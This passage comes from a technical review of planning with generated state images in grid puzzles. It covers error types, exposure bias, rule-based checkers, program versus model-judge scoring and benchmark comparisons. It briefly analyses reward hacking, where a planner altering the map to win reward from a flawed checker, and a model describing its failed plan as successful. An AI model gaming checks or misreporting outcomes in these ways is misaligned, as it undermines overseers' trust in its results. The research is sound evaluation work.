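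The feedback also differed, which could explain much of the result. The picture planner received a reward for each move, starting from a correct position. The text planner had to write the whole route before receiving a single reward, the average of its rewards per move. After an illegal move, every later move also counted as illegal. The researchers noticed a weakness in this scheme: Down, Down, Up, Down and Down, Up, Down, Down both score 0.75 on the example lake, even though the first stays on course for longer. Using the progress rate as the reward corrected this and produced the higher score of 60.1%, but the model still received only one number for the whole route. A text planner rewarded for each move from a known position might have gained as much as the picture planner.

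Another possibility is that the benefit comes from training on visual states, whether or not the model draws them. The model in *Scaffolding Minds* doesn't draw, but it scored an average of 23.0 percentage points higher on FrozenLake than a fine-tuned baseline. Other models that were trained on the same intermediate pictures but represented them differently internally gained less.

Averaged over the three tasks, a plan in pictures took 1,082 tokens, while the fine-tuned text planner used 12. The authors prefer to compare their planner with models that reason at length, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly more, at 1,179 tokens per plan. But the text planner that matched the best picture planner on 3×3 lakes, at 97.6%, used only about 11 tokens per FrozenLake plan.

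## The errors that appear in generated state images

The best image-based planner in *Visual Planning* fails on about one FrozenLake map in twelve, and some of its failures show events that the game doesn't allow. The paper's examples show the elf disappearing, moving left and right at once, or reappearing in a distant part of the lake. In one maze, the agent makes an illegal move and then follows an optimal route, so every later image looks like part of a good plan.

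### Errors on the three-by-three lake

For the plan Down, Down, Right, Right, each picture has one correct version. The table shows what can go wrong.

| Error | Example | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Elf in the wrong cell | After the first Down, the elf stands at (0,1) instead of (1,0) | The first move was Right |
| Vanished elf | The third picture has no elf | The third move could have led anywhere |
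| Duplicated elf | After the first Down, there are elves at (1,0) and (0,1) | The elf moved down and right at once |
| Jump | The elf goes straight from (0,0) to (2,0) | A move is missing |
| Erased hole | The hole at (1,1) is gone | The route across the centre is safe |
| Added hole | A second hole appears at (2,1) | The plan ends in the water |
| Moved gift | The gift appears at (2,1) | The plan reaches the gift one move early |
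| Stray pattern | A dark smudge appears on the ice at (0,2) | Nothing, unless the smudge looks like a hole |
| Blurred detail | The elf's hat has no clear outline | Nothing, as long as the elf's cell is clear |

Blur and stray patterns usually affect only how the image looks. The other errors misrepresent the plan because they change where the elf appears to be or able to go, and erasing a wall in a maze is as misleading as erasing a hole.

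An elf drawn in the wrong cell can be the hardest error to notice, because the move may still be legal. For example, an elf can move from (0,0) to (0,1), so an image showing that move looks correct unless "Down" is written beside it. In image-only planning, there is no written move to compare with the image, so an elf at (0,1) means that the model chose Right and can't count as a drawing error.

Similar errors appear in other formats. When models draw the whole route in one edit, Zhou and colleagues found lines that cross walls, run directly from start to goal, or stop early. In videos, the gift can drift, and *Video Models Reason Early* counts such videos as failures even if the elf and the gift end up together.

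Similar errors occur outside grid worlds. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) uses an image generator, Image2, to predict how a computer screen will look after each action. In one case, a shortcut that should only have moved the cursor removed and rearranged lines of code, much as a move in a grid world can erase a hole. In other cases, typing some text produced a finished flyer, skipping the formatting steps as a jump skips cells. Image2 also replaced commands, names and numbers with plausible alternatives, and a changed number is probably harder for a person to notice than an elf missing from a grid.

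### Why the pictures go wrong

One cause of errors in generated state images is exposure bias, which arises because the model is trained on correct earlier images but has to continue from its own. *Scaling Unified Multimodal Models to Long-Horizon Interleaved Generation* (Peng, Cui et al., 2026) points out that small deviations in colour, structure or composition then become part of the context for later images and may accumulate.

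*IMUG-Bench* (2026), which tests unified models over several turns, found that image scores fell with more turns for almost all models, while text scores showed no consistent trend. The paper attributes the decline to exposure bias, but part of it could occur simply because each later image has to agree with more earlier ones. *How Long Can Unified Multimodal Models Generate Images Reliably?* (2026) reports that a model may cope with 100,000 tokens of text but collapse after fewer than 20 images. It studied long mixed documents such as illustrated stories, so the limit may not apply to simple grids. Still, some of the maze solutions in Zhou and colleagues' tests needed 30 or 40 images.

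The tokenizer also causes errors. When Xu and colleagues passed original FrozenLake pictures through their tokenizer and detokenizer, with no planning involved, the results had much the same flaws as the planner's pictures. To test whether these flaws affect the planner, they replaced its picture at each step with a clean one from the environment. The exact-match score rose only from 91.6% to 92.1%, and it fell slightly on 4×4 and 6×6 lakes. Most of the visible flaws are therefore harmless to this planner, though they make the pictures less pleasant to read.

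Li and colleagues also noticed that their model often generated FrozenLake's background patterns but missed the change it was supposed to draw. This may be because the change takes up so little of the picture. A move changes two cells, which account for about 228 of Chameleon's 1,024 tokens on a 3×3 lake and only about 57 on a 6×6 lake. On the 3×3 lake, a model that copied the previous picture would get the other 796 tokens right without moving the elf. Cross-entropy gives every token equal weight, so training rewards copying the ice far more than moving the elf. The token discrepancy loss also applies to the whole picture.

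### Measuring the pictures

Li and colleagues define four measures of image quality:

- Visualization accuracy is the share of images that correctly show the change the next move should cause.
- Pattern redundancy measures how often unintended patterns appear outside the area that should change, so lower is better.
- Correctness steps is the average number of correct images before the first mistake.
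- Correctness ratio expresses that opening run as a share of the whole plan, averaged over plans.

If the elf is missing from the third of the four lake pictures and the others are right, visualization accuracy is 75%, but the plan has only two correctness steps and a correctness ratio of 50%.

The table compares the model with and without the token discrepancy loss.

| Measure | Maze, with | Maze, without | MiniBehavior, with | MiniBehavior, without |
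|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualization accuracy | 93.4% | 63.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Pattern redundancy | 10.1% | 49.3% | 4.2% | 26.3% |
| Correctness steps | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Correctness ratio | 94.5% | 69.3% | 96.2% | 77.9% |

The loss improves visualization accuracy most on large mazes. It raises accuracy from 56.1% to 90.9% on 6×6 mazes, and from 84.5% to 96.5% on 3×3 ones.

There are no such figures for FrozenLake because Li and colleagues considered its pictures too detailed for automatic scoring. They describe its generated details as blurrier than those in the other two environments. This gap matters because drawing had its largest advantage over reasoning in text on FrozenLake. The available scores measure the agent's position, but a FrozenLake score would also need to measure whether the holes stayed in place.

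### One wrong picture leads to another

An accuracy of 93.4% per image sounds high, but a plan needs many images. If errors were independent, the expected number of correct images before the first mistake would be:

```
p + p² + … + pⁿ  =  p(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)
```

Here p is the accuracy per image, n is the number of images, and the term pᵏ is the probability that the first k images are all correct. With p = 0.934 and n = 9, roughly the average number of moves in Maze, the sum is about 6.5, whereas Li and colleagues measured 8.4.

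The likely explanation is that errors cluster in some mazes, while most of the others have none. The calculation uses the average plan length, but accounting for variation in length would slightly lower the expected number and widen the gap. Differences in maze size don't explain the gap either. On 6×6 mazes alone, where plans average about 11 moves, independent errors would give about 6.5 correct images in a row, but the measured figure is 10.0. Without the token discrepancy loss, the contrast across all mazes is even greater, with 1.7 expected and 5.7 measured.

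The model also seems to recover very rarely after a mistake. On average, 8.4 of about 9.1 images (92.7%) come before the first mistake, and 93.4% of all images are correct, so hardly any correct images can come after a mistake. This makes sense in Maze because each new arrow starts where the last one ended. If the first mistake came halfway through a plan on average, only about one maze in seven would contain any mistakes, compared with 46% of nine-move plans if errors were independent.

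The evidence from MiniBehavior is less clear because it depends on how many images each plan contains. If plans average 7.8 images, one for each action, independent errors would give an expected run of 6.8 correct images, which matches the table. But the table also gives that run as 96.2% of a plan, which implies only about seven images per plan, perhaps because some plans stop at a failed action. With seven images, the expected run is 6.2, so there is some clustering of errors.

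Clustered errors mostly make the images easier to inspect. Many plans contain no wrong images, and in Maze the first wrong image is a reason to distrust everything after it.

### How often plans break the rules

For image-only planning, the most useful figures come from Xu and colleagues, who counted how many of the plans that failed to find a shortest route contained at least one illegal transition. The last two columns below use the exact-match scores to convert these counts into a share of all plans. On FrozenLake after reinforcement learning, for example, 8.4% of plans fail and 36.9% of those failures contain an illegal transition, which is 3.1% of all plans.

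| Environment | Failed plans, reinforcement learning | Failed plans, imitation | All plans, reinforcement learning | All plans, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 36.9% | 60.6% | 3.1% | 14.9% |
| Maze | 25.1% | 73.7% | 6.4% | 30.2% |
| MiniBehavior | 29.6% | 78.3% | 7.2% | 51.8% |

The shares of failed plans understate the improvement, because reinforcement learning also made failures much rarer. On MiniBehavior, more than half of the imitation model's plans broke a rule, and reinforcement learning reduced this to about one in fourteen. The reward of −5 for illegal transitions probably contributed to the drop, but the two models also differ in their starting point and in the reward for progress, so the figures can't isolate the penalty's effect.

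After reinforcement learning, most failed plans contain only legal moves but loop, take a detour, or stop short of the goal. Someone who checks only whether the elf stays out of the water would approve them, and in FrozenLake this would usually lead to some wasted steps.

The figures for illegal transitions combine planning errors with drawing errors. An image that clearly shows the elf in the hole may be an accurate drawing of a bad move, whereas an image in which the elf has vanished is a drawing error that leaves the intended move unknown. Without written moves, it is difficult to see how anyone could separate the two.

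### Training on imperfect pictures

The direct remedy for exposure bias is to train the model with its own generated images as input. Peng and colleagues do this in a short additional training stage they call self-rollout. The model generates part of a sequence, and these images replace some of the correct ones in its history. The target is still the correct next image, so the model doesn't learn to imitate its own errors.

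One method combines self-rollout with a visual memory. The model first draws reference images, for example of a story's main character, and keeps them available throughout. It also retrieves earlier pictures of the current scene and leaves out most other earlier pictures. On a benchmark of illustrated stories, the whole method scored 3.35 out of 5 for scene consistency. UniLongGen, from *How Long Can Unified Multimodal Models Generate Images Reliably?*, removes less relevant pictures from the history without any training, and scored 2.61 on the same underlying model. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from self-rollout.

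Self-rollout could teach a model to draw illegal moves on a grid. Suppose the elf should be at (1,0) after the first Down, but the model draws it at (0,1). The correct picture after the second Down shows the elf at (2,0), so training on that target teaches the model to move the elf from (0,1) to (2,0) in one step. In outcome prediction, this may still lead to the right answer, since the moves are fixed and the elf ends up where it should, but the sequence of pictures contains a jump. In route finding, a better target would follow legally from the picture the model actually drew.

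### Uni-Plan and self-discriminated filtering

Another approach accepts that some pictures will be wrong and tries to discard them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models*, built a planner called Uni-Plan in which BAGEL does every job, including judging its own pictures. For tasks where the whole scene is visible, it works like this:

1. BAGEL looks at the current picture and proposes several actions.
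2. It draws the result of each action, in some tasks several times.
3. It looks at the pictures before and after, and names the action that would lead from one to the other. If this is not the action from the first step, the system discards the new picture.
4. It counts the objects in both pictures, and the system discards the new one if the counts differ.
5. It estimates how many steps remain from each surviving picture, and the search continues from the best few.

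Sun and colleagues call the third step self-discriminated filtering, which relies on the idea that large models are often better at checking a picture than at drawing one. In the first version of the paper, Sun and colleagues explain that they added the object count because objects occasionally went missing or appeared twice.

After training on 500 example runs per task, Uni-Plan solved 95% of FrozenLake problems, 83% of Mini-BEHAVIOR problems and 73% of Language Table problems, which involve rearranging blocks on a table. BAGEL reasoning step by step in text solved 43%, 48% and 51%. Uni-Plan did about as well when it used Lumina-DiMOO, another unified model, instead of BAGEL. GPT-5 with a code interpreter did better than Uni-Plan on FrozenLake (98%) and Language Table (90%), but worse on Mini-BEHAVIOR (68%).

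These scores reflect the whole search. A separate test on Language Table shows what the filter adds:

| Plans kept at each step | Actions tried per plan | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27% | 23% |
| 1 | 4 | 55% | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 63% | 25% |

Without the filter, a wider search brought almost no benefit. One plausible reason is that the search picks the picture that seems closest to the goal, and a wrong picture can easily seem closest. Trying more actions then gives the planner more chances to pick a wrong picture. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the main results give 73% for the same search width.

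The FrozenLake score is weak evidence of the filter's effect because Uni-Plan generates only one image per action there, as it does in Mini-BEHAVIOR, so the filter can only accept the image or drop the action. Video Language Planning, an earlier system with no such filter, scored 94% on FrozenLake in the same tests but only 28% on Language Table. The filter is probably more useful on Language Table because an instruction such as "move green cube to yellow star" has many correct results and even more that are slightly wrong.

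Some errors still get through. In one Language Table plan, BAGEL drew a block in the wrong place, and the next action continued from that mistake. In another, an object vanished from the picture, and the planner kept moving other objects to the spot. Sun and colleagues note that the system draws only a few pictures per action, and all of them may be wrong. Accurate pictures don't guarantee a good plan. In one FrozenLake example, BAGEL favored a cell that looked close to the gift, even though holes blocked the way between them.

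### A blind spot in common

The checks also don't test whether the rest of the lake stayed the same, and more samples wouldn't close this gap. Suppose the elf on the three-by-three lake is at (1,0) and BAGEL is evaluating a move right, into the hole. It generates a picture with the elf at (1,1) on solid ice and the hole at (0,2). BAGEL then correctly identifies Right as the action connecting the two pictures, so the new picture passes the filter. It also passes the object count, since there is still one elf, one hole and one gift, even though it shows a fatal move as safe.

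Here even a perfect judge would answer both questions correctly. A judge that shares its weights with the generator adds another risk, because it may misread the same things it draws incorrectly. If BAGEL has trouble telling a dark patch of ice from a hole, it could paint one in place of the other and then fail to notice. Sun and colleagues' tests offer some reassurance, since BAGEL usually distinguished correct pictures from incorrect ones. But that result is an average over the tasks they tried, and a self-check is least likely to catch errors that the generator and judge share.

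*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) tests a model that predicts the results of its own actions. In one example, the model described its chosen plan as successful, but the plan failed when the system carried it out. In a Pacman game from the same work, the ghost caught Pacman at action 17, but the model had drawn seven further states in which Pacman was still alive and the game went on.

A separate judge with its own source of information avoids part of this problem. The planner in *Video Models Reason Early* uses a small program that tracks the elf through unfinished videos and compares the elf's path with the known positions of the holes and the gift. On 4×4 lakes, the program's top two candidates succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 40.7% for random candidates. Because the program takes the hole positions from the original map, it still accounts for a hole that the video model has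 painted over.

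## Checking generated grid images against the rules

The elf tracker in *Video Models Reason Early* follows only the elf, so it can't detect that a hole has disappeared from the picture. A rule checker can detect this because it is a program that reads a state image back into grid positions and tests the change against the environment's rules.

### The procedure

For the three-by-three lake, a thorough checker needs the original map as data, the elf's starting cell, the generated pictures in order, and any moves the model wrote. It handles each picture in turn:

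1. It divides the picture into nine equal cells.
2. It classifies each cell as elf, ice, hole, gift or unreadable.
3. It compares the picture with the previous state to find where the elf went, and with the original map to confirm that nothing else changed.
4. It infers the move from the two positions. An elf that was at (0,0) and is now at (1,0) has moved down.
5. It tests the move. The elf must have moved exactly one cell, not diagonally, and the original map must not have a hole there. If the model also wrote a move, the two must agree.
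6. It looks up how many moves remain, using distances from a breadth-first search of the original map.
7. At the first failure, it stops and reports the step and the reason.

Stopping at the first failure makes sense because later pictures build on the wrong state and may still look legal. "Unreadable" needs to be a separate result from "illegal", since a smeared elf in a safe cell is not evidence of a bad plan. The elf also covers whatever is beneath it, so when it stands on the gift's cell, the checker has to use the map to know the gift is there.

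### The checker in *Visual Planning*

Xu and colleagues wrote a program of this kind to compute the rewards for their picture planner. It takes two pictures, the previous state and the candidate for the next one, and divides both into cells. It converts them to greyscale so that small differences in colour matter less than differences in shape. It then makes two measurements. The first is intersection over union, or IoU:

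```
IoU(A, B)  =  |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two shapes overlap by dividing the number of pixels in both shapes by the number in at least one. The program compares the cell that held the agent in the previous picture with every cell in the new picture. It treats the cell with the highest IoU as the agent's new position and infers the move from the change in position.

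The second measurement is the mean squared error (MSE) between a cell's pixels in the previous picture and in the new one. If it exceeds a threshold, the program treats the cell as changed. If two cells have changed, the agent has probably moved from one to the other. If only one has changed, the program treats the agent as missing and rejects the picture.

MiniBehavior needs two more rules. The program detects a pick-up when the IoU between the printer's old cell and the same cell in the new picture falls below a threshold. It infers a drop when the MSE of a table cell increases greatly. Both rules detect that a cell has changed without identifying what it now contains. If the model mistakenly erases the printer while the agent is next to it, the picture looks the same as a successful pick-up.

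Xu and colleagues don't give the thresholds or explain how they turn grey pixels into the shapes that IoU requires, and they leave out further edge cases for brevity. Some of the cases below depend on these details.

### Five pictures of the example lake

The checker can be run by hand on a made-up example in which each cell has 16 pixels, each dark (1) or light (0). Ice has no dark pixels. The elf has 6, and the hole has 12, including all 6 of the elf's. The gift has 4, 2 of which overlap the elf's. An elf has an IoU of 1 with another elf, 6/12 = 0.5 with the hole, 2/8 = 0.25 with the gift, and 0 with ice. When the elf enters or leaves an ice cell, 6 of the 16 pixels change, so the MSE is 0.375. When the hole turns to ice, the MSE is 0.75. The threshold in this example is 0.2.

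In the previous picture, the elf stands at (0,0). The table shows five possible next pictures.

| Next picture | Best match for the elf | Changed cells | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal move: elf at (1,0) | (1,0), IoU 1 | (0,0) and (1,0) | Accepted as Down |
| Jump: elf at (2,0) | (2,0), IoU 1 | (0,0) and (2,0) | Rejected |
| Vanished elf | (1,1), IoU 0.5 | (0,0) | Rejected |
| Duplicated elf: at (1,0) and (0,1) | A tie, both with IoU 1 | (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) | Undetermined |
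| Elf at (1,0), hole erased | (1,0), IoU 1 | (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) | Undetermined |

The legal move shortens the distance to the gift from four moves to three, so the picture counts as progress. Like the legal move, the jump changes exactly two cells, and the program rejects it only because no allowed move travels two cells at once.

The vanished elf shows why the program needs both measurements. Some cell always has the highest IoU, even when the image contains no elf. Here that cell is the hole, so a program using IoU alone would place the elf there, diagonally from where it started. The MSE test shows that the elf vanished instead of moving, because only its old cell has changed.

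The published description has no rule for a tie or for three changed cells, so the result for the duplicated elf is undefined. The result is defined for a variant of this error in which one elf stays at (0,0) and a copy appears at (1,0). Only (1,0) changes, so the program reports a disappearance. It correctly rejects the picture but gives the wrong reason, which would matter to a person reading the program's report.

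The erased hole is the most worrying case. A program that requires exactly two changed cells would reject the picture, but one that uses only the best match for the elf would accept it as an ordinary move down. Xu and colleagues' description fits both programs, so we can't tell from the paper alone whether their checker catches an erased hole.

### How an altered map becomes the reference

Suppose the program accepts the picture with the erased hole and uses it as the previous state for the next comparison. The model then draws the elf moving right, from (1,0) to (1,1). Exactly two cells change, the elf moves one cell, and the previous picture shows ice at the destination. The next two moves, Down and Right, also look legal. If the program also reads the holes from the previous picture, it approves a route through the water, because the error is visible only in the earlier comparison, where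 the hole disappeared.

The hole can also fade away gradually without any picture failing the check. Suppose its 12 dark pixels go from 1 to 0 in four equal steps. The MSE between each picture and the previous one is 12 × 0.25² / 16 = 0.047, far below the threshold of 0.2. If the checker instead compared each picture with the original map, it would flag the third, which has an MSE of 12 × 0.75² / 16 = 0.42.

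The checker should use the previous state only for what the last move could have changed, and the original map for holes, walls and the goal. In MiniBehavior, a legal move can remove the printer from the floor, so the checker has to keep its own copy of the room. It updates that copy only by applying accepted actions, never from a generated image.

In *Visual Planning*, this problem affects training less than it might seem, because the picture before each candidate in reinforcement learning always comes from a correct route, so an earlier drawing error can't become the reference. The paper's exact-match score is also partly protected. It compares the plan's moves with shortest routes on the real map, so a plan that crosses an erased hole would score zero. But a plan that erases the hole and goes around it could still count as perfect, even though one of its pictures would mislead anyone who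 relied on it.

### Scoring against a known solution

If a puzzle has only one solution, a program can compare each generated picture with the correct one without using the previous picture. *Uni-MMMU* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for unified models, uses this approach. Its mazes are 6×6 grids without loops, so each has only one route from start to goal, which takes 2 to 10 moves. The model alternates between naming a move and drawing the resulting maze.

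The checking program crops the maze from the picture and compares the colour of each pixel with a fixed palette: black for walls, white for paths, blue for the agent's block and green for the goal. It assigns each cell to a category by a 75% majority of its pixels (80% for sliding-tile puzzles), so a small smudge doesn't matter. It then reports the share of pictures that match the correct grid and the share of puzzles in which every picture matches. It scores the written moves separately.

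Because the whole grid has to match, this method catches an erased wall as readily as a misplaced agent. The picture scores were close to zero. GPT-4.1, using GPT-image as an external image generator, named 49.0% of the maze moves correctly, but only 0.8% of its pictures matched. BAGEL scored zero on both. Zou and colleagues found that BAGEL tended to add meaningless symbols that made its pictures impossible to parse. GPT-image kept its pictures consistent with one another but sometimes distorted the layout of walls and paths. An unreadable picture and a clear picture of the wrong state both count as failures, so a score of zero alone can't show which problem a model has.

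*MMGR* also parses generated images automatically. It scores solutions to its 240 mazes with a fixed program that works on pixels, and it uses text-recognition software to read the digits in Sudoku solutions.

AMAZE, the puzzle set that Zhou and colleagues built for single-edit planning, needs a different kind of check because the model draws the whole route at once. Its main measures compare the cells on the drawn route with those on the reference route:

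```
coverage   =  share of the reference route that the model drew
violation  =  share of the drawn route that lies off the reference
PASS       =  max(0, coverage − violation)
```

A PASS of 1 means that the two routes match exactly. Below 1, a fatal route can score higher than a safe one. The reference on the example lake could be Down, Down, Right, Right, which covers five cells, including the start. A line for Down, Right, Down, Right shares four of those cells and has one cell off the reference, in the hole, so its PASS is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The safe route Right, Right, Down, Down shares only the start and the gift, so its PASS is max(0, 0.4 − 0.6) = 0.

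AMAZE measures pixel fidelity separately, with one MSE for cells on the reference route and another for the rest of the picture. This is useful because a picture can reproduce the maze accurately without showing a correct route. Before any special training, BAGEL's pictures were closer to the correct pixels than Nano Banana Pro's in both areas, but BAGEL solved no mazes on its first attempt, while Nano Banana Pro solved a few.

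Zhou and colleagues tested their program against three people, who judged 50 pictures per task from each model. The program and the people agreed 98% of the time. However, most models solved very few puzzles, so a program that marked every picture wrong would also have agreed with people most of the time. The disagreements came from human mistakes on complicated puzzles, from very faint routes, and from changes outside the route. The program's pixel measure for the rest of the picture helps detect changes outside the route, which would include an erased wall or hole.

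### Scoring programs compared with model judges

Many benchmarks use a vision-language model instead of a parser to judge the output. *VBVR-Pro* uses a separate scoring program for each of its 100 test tasks and compares these programs with several vision-language model judges.

Their programs find objects by colour and outline, follow them from frame to frame, and use text recognition for digits and labels. They then score properties such as position, shape and number, and mostly avoid comparing pixels. An elf drawn slightly off-centre can still count as in the right cell, whereas a strict pixel comparison might reject it.

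For flexible requirements, the programs add up weighted scores. For hard rules they multiply, so that a violation lowers everything else. In one task, an agent has to collect a key and then reach a door without crossing walls:

```
S       =  T · (0.4 + 0.6·g_wall) · (0.4 + 0.6·g_key)
g_wall  =  max(0.4, 1 − 0.15·n)
g_key   =  1 if the agent reaches the key, otherwise 0.25
```

T is the average of three scores for the path: how close it stays to the best route, how much of that route it covers, and whether it avoids jumps. The number n counts the wall cells that the agent enters. With a perfect T, the penalties work out as follows:

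| Violation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One wall cell entered | 0.91 |
| Four or more wall cells entered | 0.64 |
| Key missed | 0.55 |
| Key missed and four or more wall cells entered | 0.35 |

The paper's claim that a single violation sharply reduces the score is true of missing the key, but entering one wall cell lowers the score by only 9%, apart from any effect on T. A graded score is helpful for comparing or training models because it distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Someone deciding whether to let a robot follow the path needs n itself, and should reject the plan if n is above zero.

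To compare the programs with human judgement, the researchers took the output of eight video models on one problem from each task. Ten people rated both videos in every pair of models on a four-level scale from fully correct to complete failure. The researchers then converted both the pairs of ratings and the automatic scores into four outcomes: a win for the first video, a win for the second, a tie between failures, or a tie at a better level.

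| Evaluator | Agreement with individual human votes |
|---|---|
| Scoring programs | above 0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.52 |
| Human ceiling | 0.77 |

The ceiling is below 1 because people disagree about close cases. The programs beat GPT-5.5 by a moderate margin, which may depend partly on the conversion, since it treated scores within 0.05 of each other as a tie for every evaluator. The programs did much better at ranking the eight models overall, and their order matched the human order exactly on the tasks outside the training set. Ranking models is easier because errors on individual videos can average out, which can't happen when a person checks a single plan.

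The larger difference was in consistency. When six model judges scored the same videos again, with the setting that should minimise randomness, between 55% and 93% of the scores changed, depending on the judge. Each judge's largest change was between 0.09 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the programs' scores changed. Programs can still make mistakes, but these are easier to find and correct because they are repeatable.

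The judges also scored some wrong answers too high and some correct answers too low. In a colour-mixing task, three of them gave at least 0.80 to a ball of the wrong colour, which the program scored at 0.40. In a pattern-completion task, they gave a correct answer between 0.24 and 0.80, while the program gave it 0.94.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A strict threshold makes sense for approving plans, because accepting a bad picture can send the elf into the water, while rejecting a good one usually only means another attempt. During training, false rejections are also harmful because they teach the model to avoid correct moves.

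No single MSE threshold works for every case. In the 16-pixel example, if blurring shifts 6 of the hole's pixels by 0.5, the MSE is 6 × 0.25 / 16 = 0.094, although the hole is still clearly visible. A larger maze cell might be 64 pixels on each side, with a wall two pixels thick along one edge. If the wall disappears, its 128 pixels change from 1 to 0, and the MSE is only 128 / 4,096 = 0.031. Any threshold low enough to catch the missing wall would also reject the blurred hole. A checker needs a separate test for walls, or a drawing style that avoids the problem. In *Uni-MMMU*, for example, walls fill whole cells, so a missing wall changes every pixel in its cell.

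The *Visual Planning* checker uses greyscale, which makes it less sensitive to slight colour changes but makes objects with different colours and the same brightness harder to tell apart. A program that relies on colour avoids this problem, but may fail when the model draws the right scene in slightly wrong shades.

### Training a planner against an imperfect checker

Reinforcement learning makes a checker's mistakes more serious because the planner adapts to whatever is rewarded. If the *Visual Planning* checker misses an erased hole, the faulty picture gets the same reward as the clean one, so training doesn't discourage the error. A checker that also read the map from generated pictures and rewarded whole plans could even encourage it. Erasing a hole on a large lake can open a shorter route, so the planner could get a higher reward by altering the map than by solving it.

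*VBVR-Pro* trained the same video model in two ways, changing only whether the reward came from the scoring programs or from a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B. With the model as judge, performance dropped temporarily after about 400 training steps. Objects in the videos still moved mostly as they should, but the white backgrounds were turning grey. The judge apparently didn't penalise this reliably, so the fault grew until about step 500, after which it largely disappeared. A grey background is harmless in itself, but the same kind of error could darken a patch of ice until it looks like a hole.

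After training, the model rewarded by programs scored 0.548 and the one rewarded by the judge scored 0.508, up from 0.470 before training. This comparison favours the programs because they also computed the scores. The comparison is fairer on the 50 tasks left out of training, which have their own scoring programs, and there the gap was smaller (0.377 versus 0.345). Training took 5.1 days with the programs and 8.3 days with the judge, because the judge needed half of the GPU memory.

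*Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger contrast on mazes and robot navigation. In its reinforcement learning experiments with video models, rewards from multimodal models failed catastrophically and could lead to degenerate solutions, while rewards computed from the task's rules kept training stable.

A model trained to imitate correct examples still needs a checker. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained only by imitation solved a Sokoban puzzle with a believable but illegal shortcut. The paper reports that rule-based rewards then raised success rates on Sokoban, mazes and FlowFree, another puzzle game. Splitting the reward into several detailed parts helped most on tasks the model rarely solved, where a pass-or-fail score would almost always have been a fail.

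### Known maps and fixed drawing styles

All these programs depend on an environment prepared for them. The *Visual Planning* checker relies on cells lining up from one picture to the next, so an image shifted by half a cell could make every cell appear to change. Zou and colleagues chose plain graphics and a fixed palette to make parsing reliable, and acknowledge that the resulting puzzles may lack the noise and variety of real images. Scoring programs that detect coloured objects handle small shifts better, but someone still has to specify which colours matter and write new rules for each task.

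Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their pixel comparison may not work in more complex scenes. They suggest using software that outlines objects, or a model such as Gemini that judges directly whether a change is valid. Outlining would help to find an elf in a photograph of a frozen pond, but the checker would still need a reliable map of the holes. If the planner's own model produces that map and misses a hole, the hole will be missing from both the map and the generated images, so the checker will accept a route through it.

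## Testing whether drawn states improve planning

To find out whether drawing states improves planning, researchers have to compare the same model on the same puzzles with and without the drawings. Checking the drawings against the puzzle's rules is not enough, because a model could draw every state correctly and still choose its moves no better than it would without drawing.

### What a fair test compares

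A fair test runs the same model on each puzzle under three conditions. In the text-only condition, the model sees the starting picture and reasons in words. In the self-generated condition, it draws images while it plans. In the oracle condition, a program makes correct images and gives them to the model in place of its own.

On the three-by-three lake, the model might begin with Right. The program then draws the elf at (0,1), with the hole still at (1,1), and the model chooses its next move from that picture. The program has to draw the result of the model's own move, even a bad one, because drawing the next state on a shortest route instead would reveal a correct move.

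The difference in score between oracle images and text alone shows whether correct images help this model. The difference between oracle images and the model's own images shows how much its drawing errors lower its score. Both differences need to be measured separately for easy and hard puzzles, because gains on short routes and losses on long ones can cancel out in the average. The scoring program should replay the moves on the real map so that it accepts either safe route around the hole.

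VGAU-Diag, the test suite that Zhu and colleagues built, follows most of this design. It has 100 puzzles from each of six families:

| Family | Board | Task | Moves: easy | Moves: medium | Moves: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10×10 | Reach the goal | 1–6 | 7–17 | 18–30 |
| Sokoban | 10×10 | Push one box onto a target | 1–8 | 10–16 | 20–39 |
| Path | 10×10 | Name the letters along the route | 2–5 | 8–14 | 18–25 |
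| Onet | 6×6 | Clear the board by removing matching pairs of fruit | 4–6 | 7–10 | 12–16 |
| Parking | 8×8 | Slide other vehicles aside so that a red car can leave | 1–5 | 8–16 | 18–34 |
| Klotski | 6×6 | Slide blocks until the largest one reaches its goal | 1–4 | 6–10 | 15–20 |

The easy scores move in steps of five points, which implies only 20 easy puzzles per family. In most families, the main scores count any legal solution of the shortest possible length as correct, and a separate set of scores also counts longer ones. Path is stricter, since the letters have to match exactly.

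The suite covers three ways of using images:

- **Coordinate grid.** The model redraws the starting picture with grid lines and writes the row and column in every cell. It then reasons in words.
- **Step-by-step states.** The model names a move, draws the resulting state, and continues from there.
- **Drawn solution.** The model draws its answer on the puzzle, for example as a red line through the maze.

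Only the step-by-step method produces state images. The coordinate grid shows nothing but the starting position, in a form that is easier to read.

### A grid helped and state images did not

Google's image model Nano Banana 2 was the strongest unified model in the study. The table gives its percentage scores on the easy puzzles.

| Family | Text only | Own grid | Own states | Own drawn solution | Oracle grid | Oracle states |
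|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 35 | 55 | 10 | 15 | 85 | 20 |
| Sokoban | 20 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Path | 25 | 50 | 30 | 45 | 90 | 30 |
| Onet | 35 | 70 | 15 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Parking | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| Klotski | 10 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 25 |

The rise from 35% to 55% on Maze is only four more mazes solved out of 20, which could be luck, but the model's own grid helped in all six families. The scores add up to 27 of 120 puzzles solved with text only and 54 with a self-drawn grid. The model solved 18 with its own state images and 26 with correct ones, both fewer than with text only.

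So drawing helped this model a good deal, but drawing the states of the plan did not, even when a program did the drawing.

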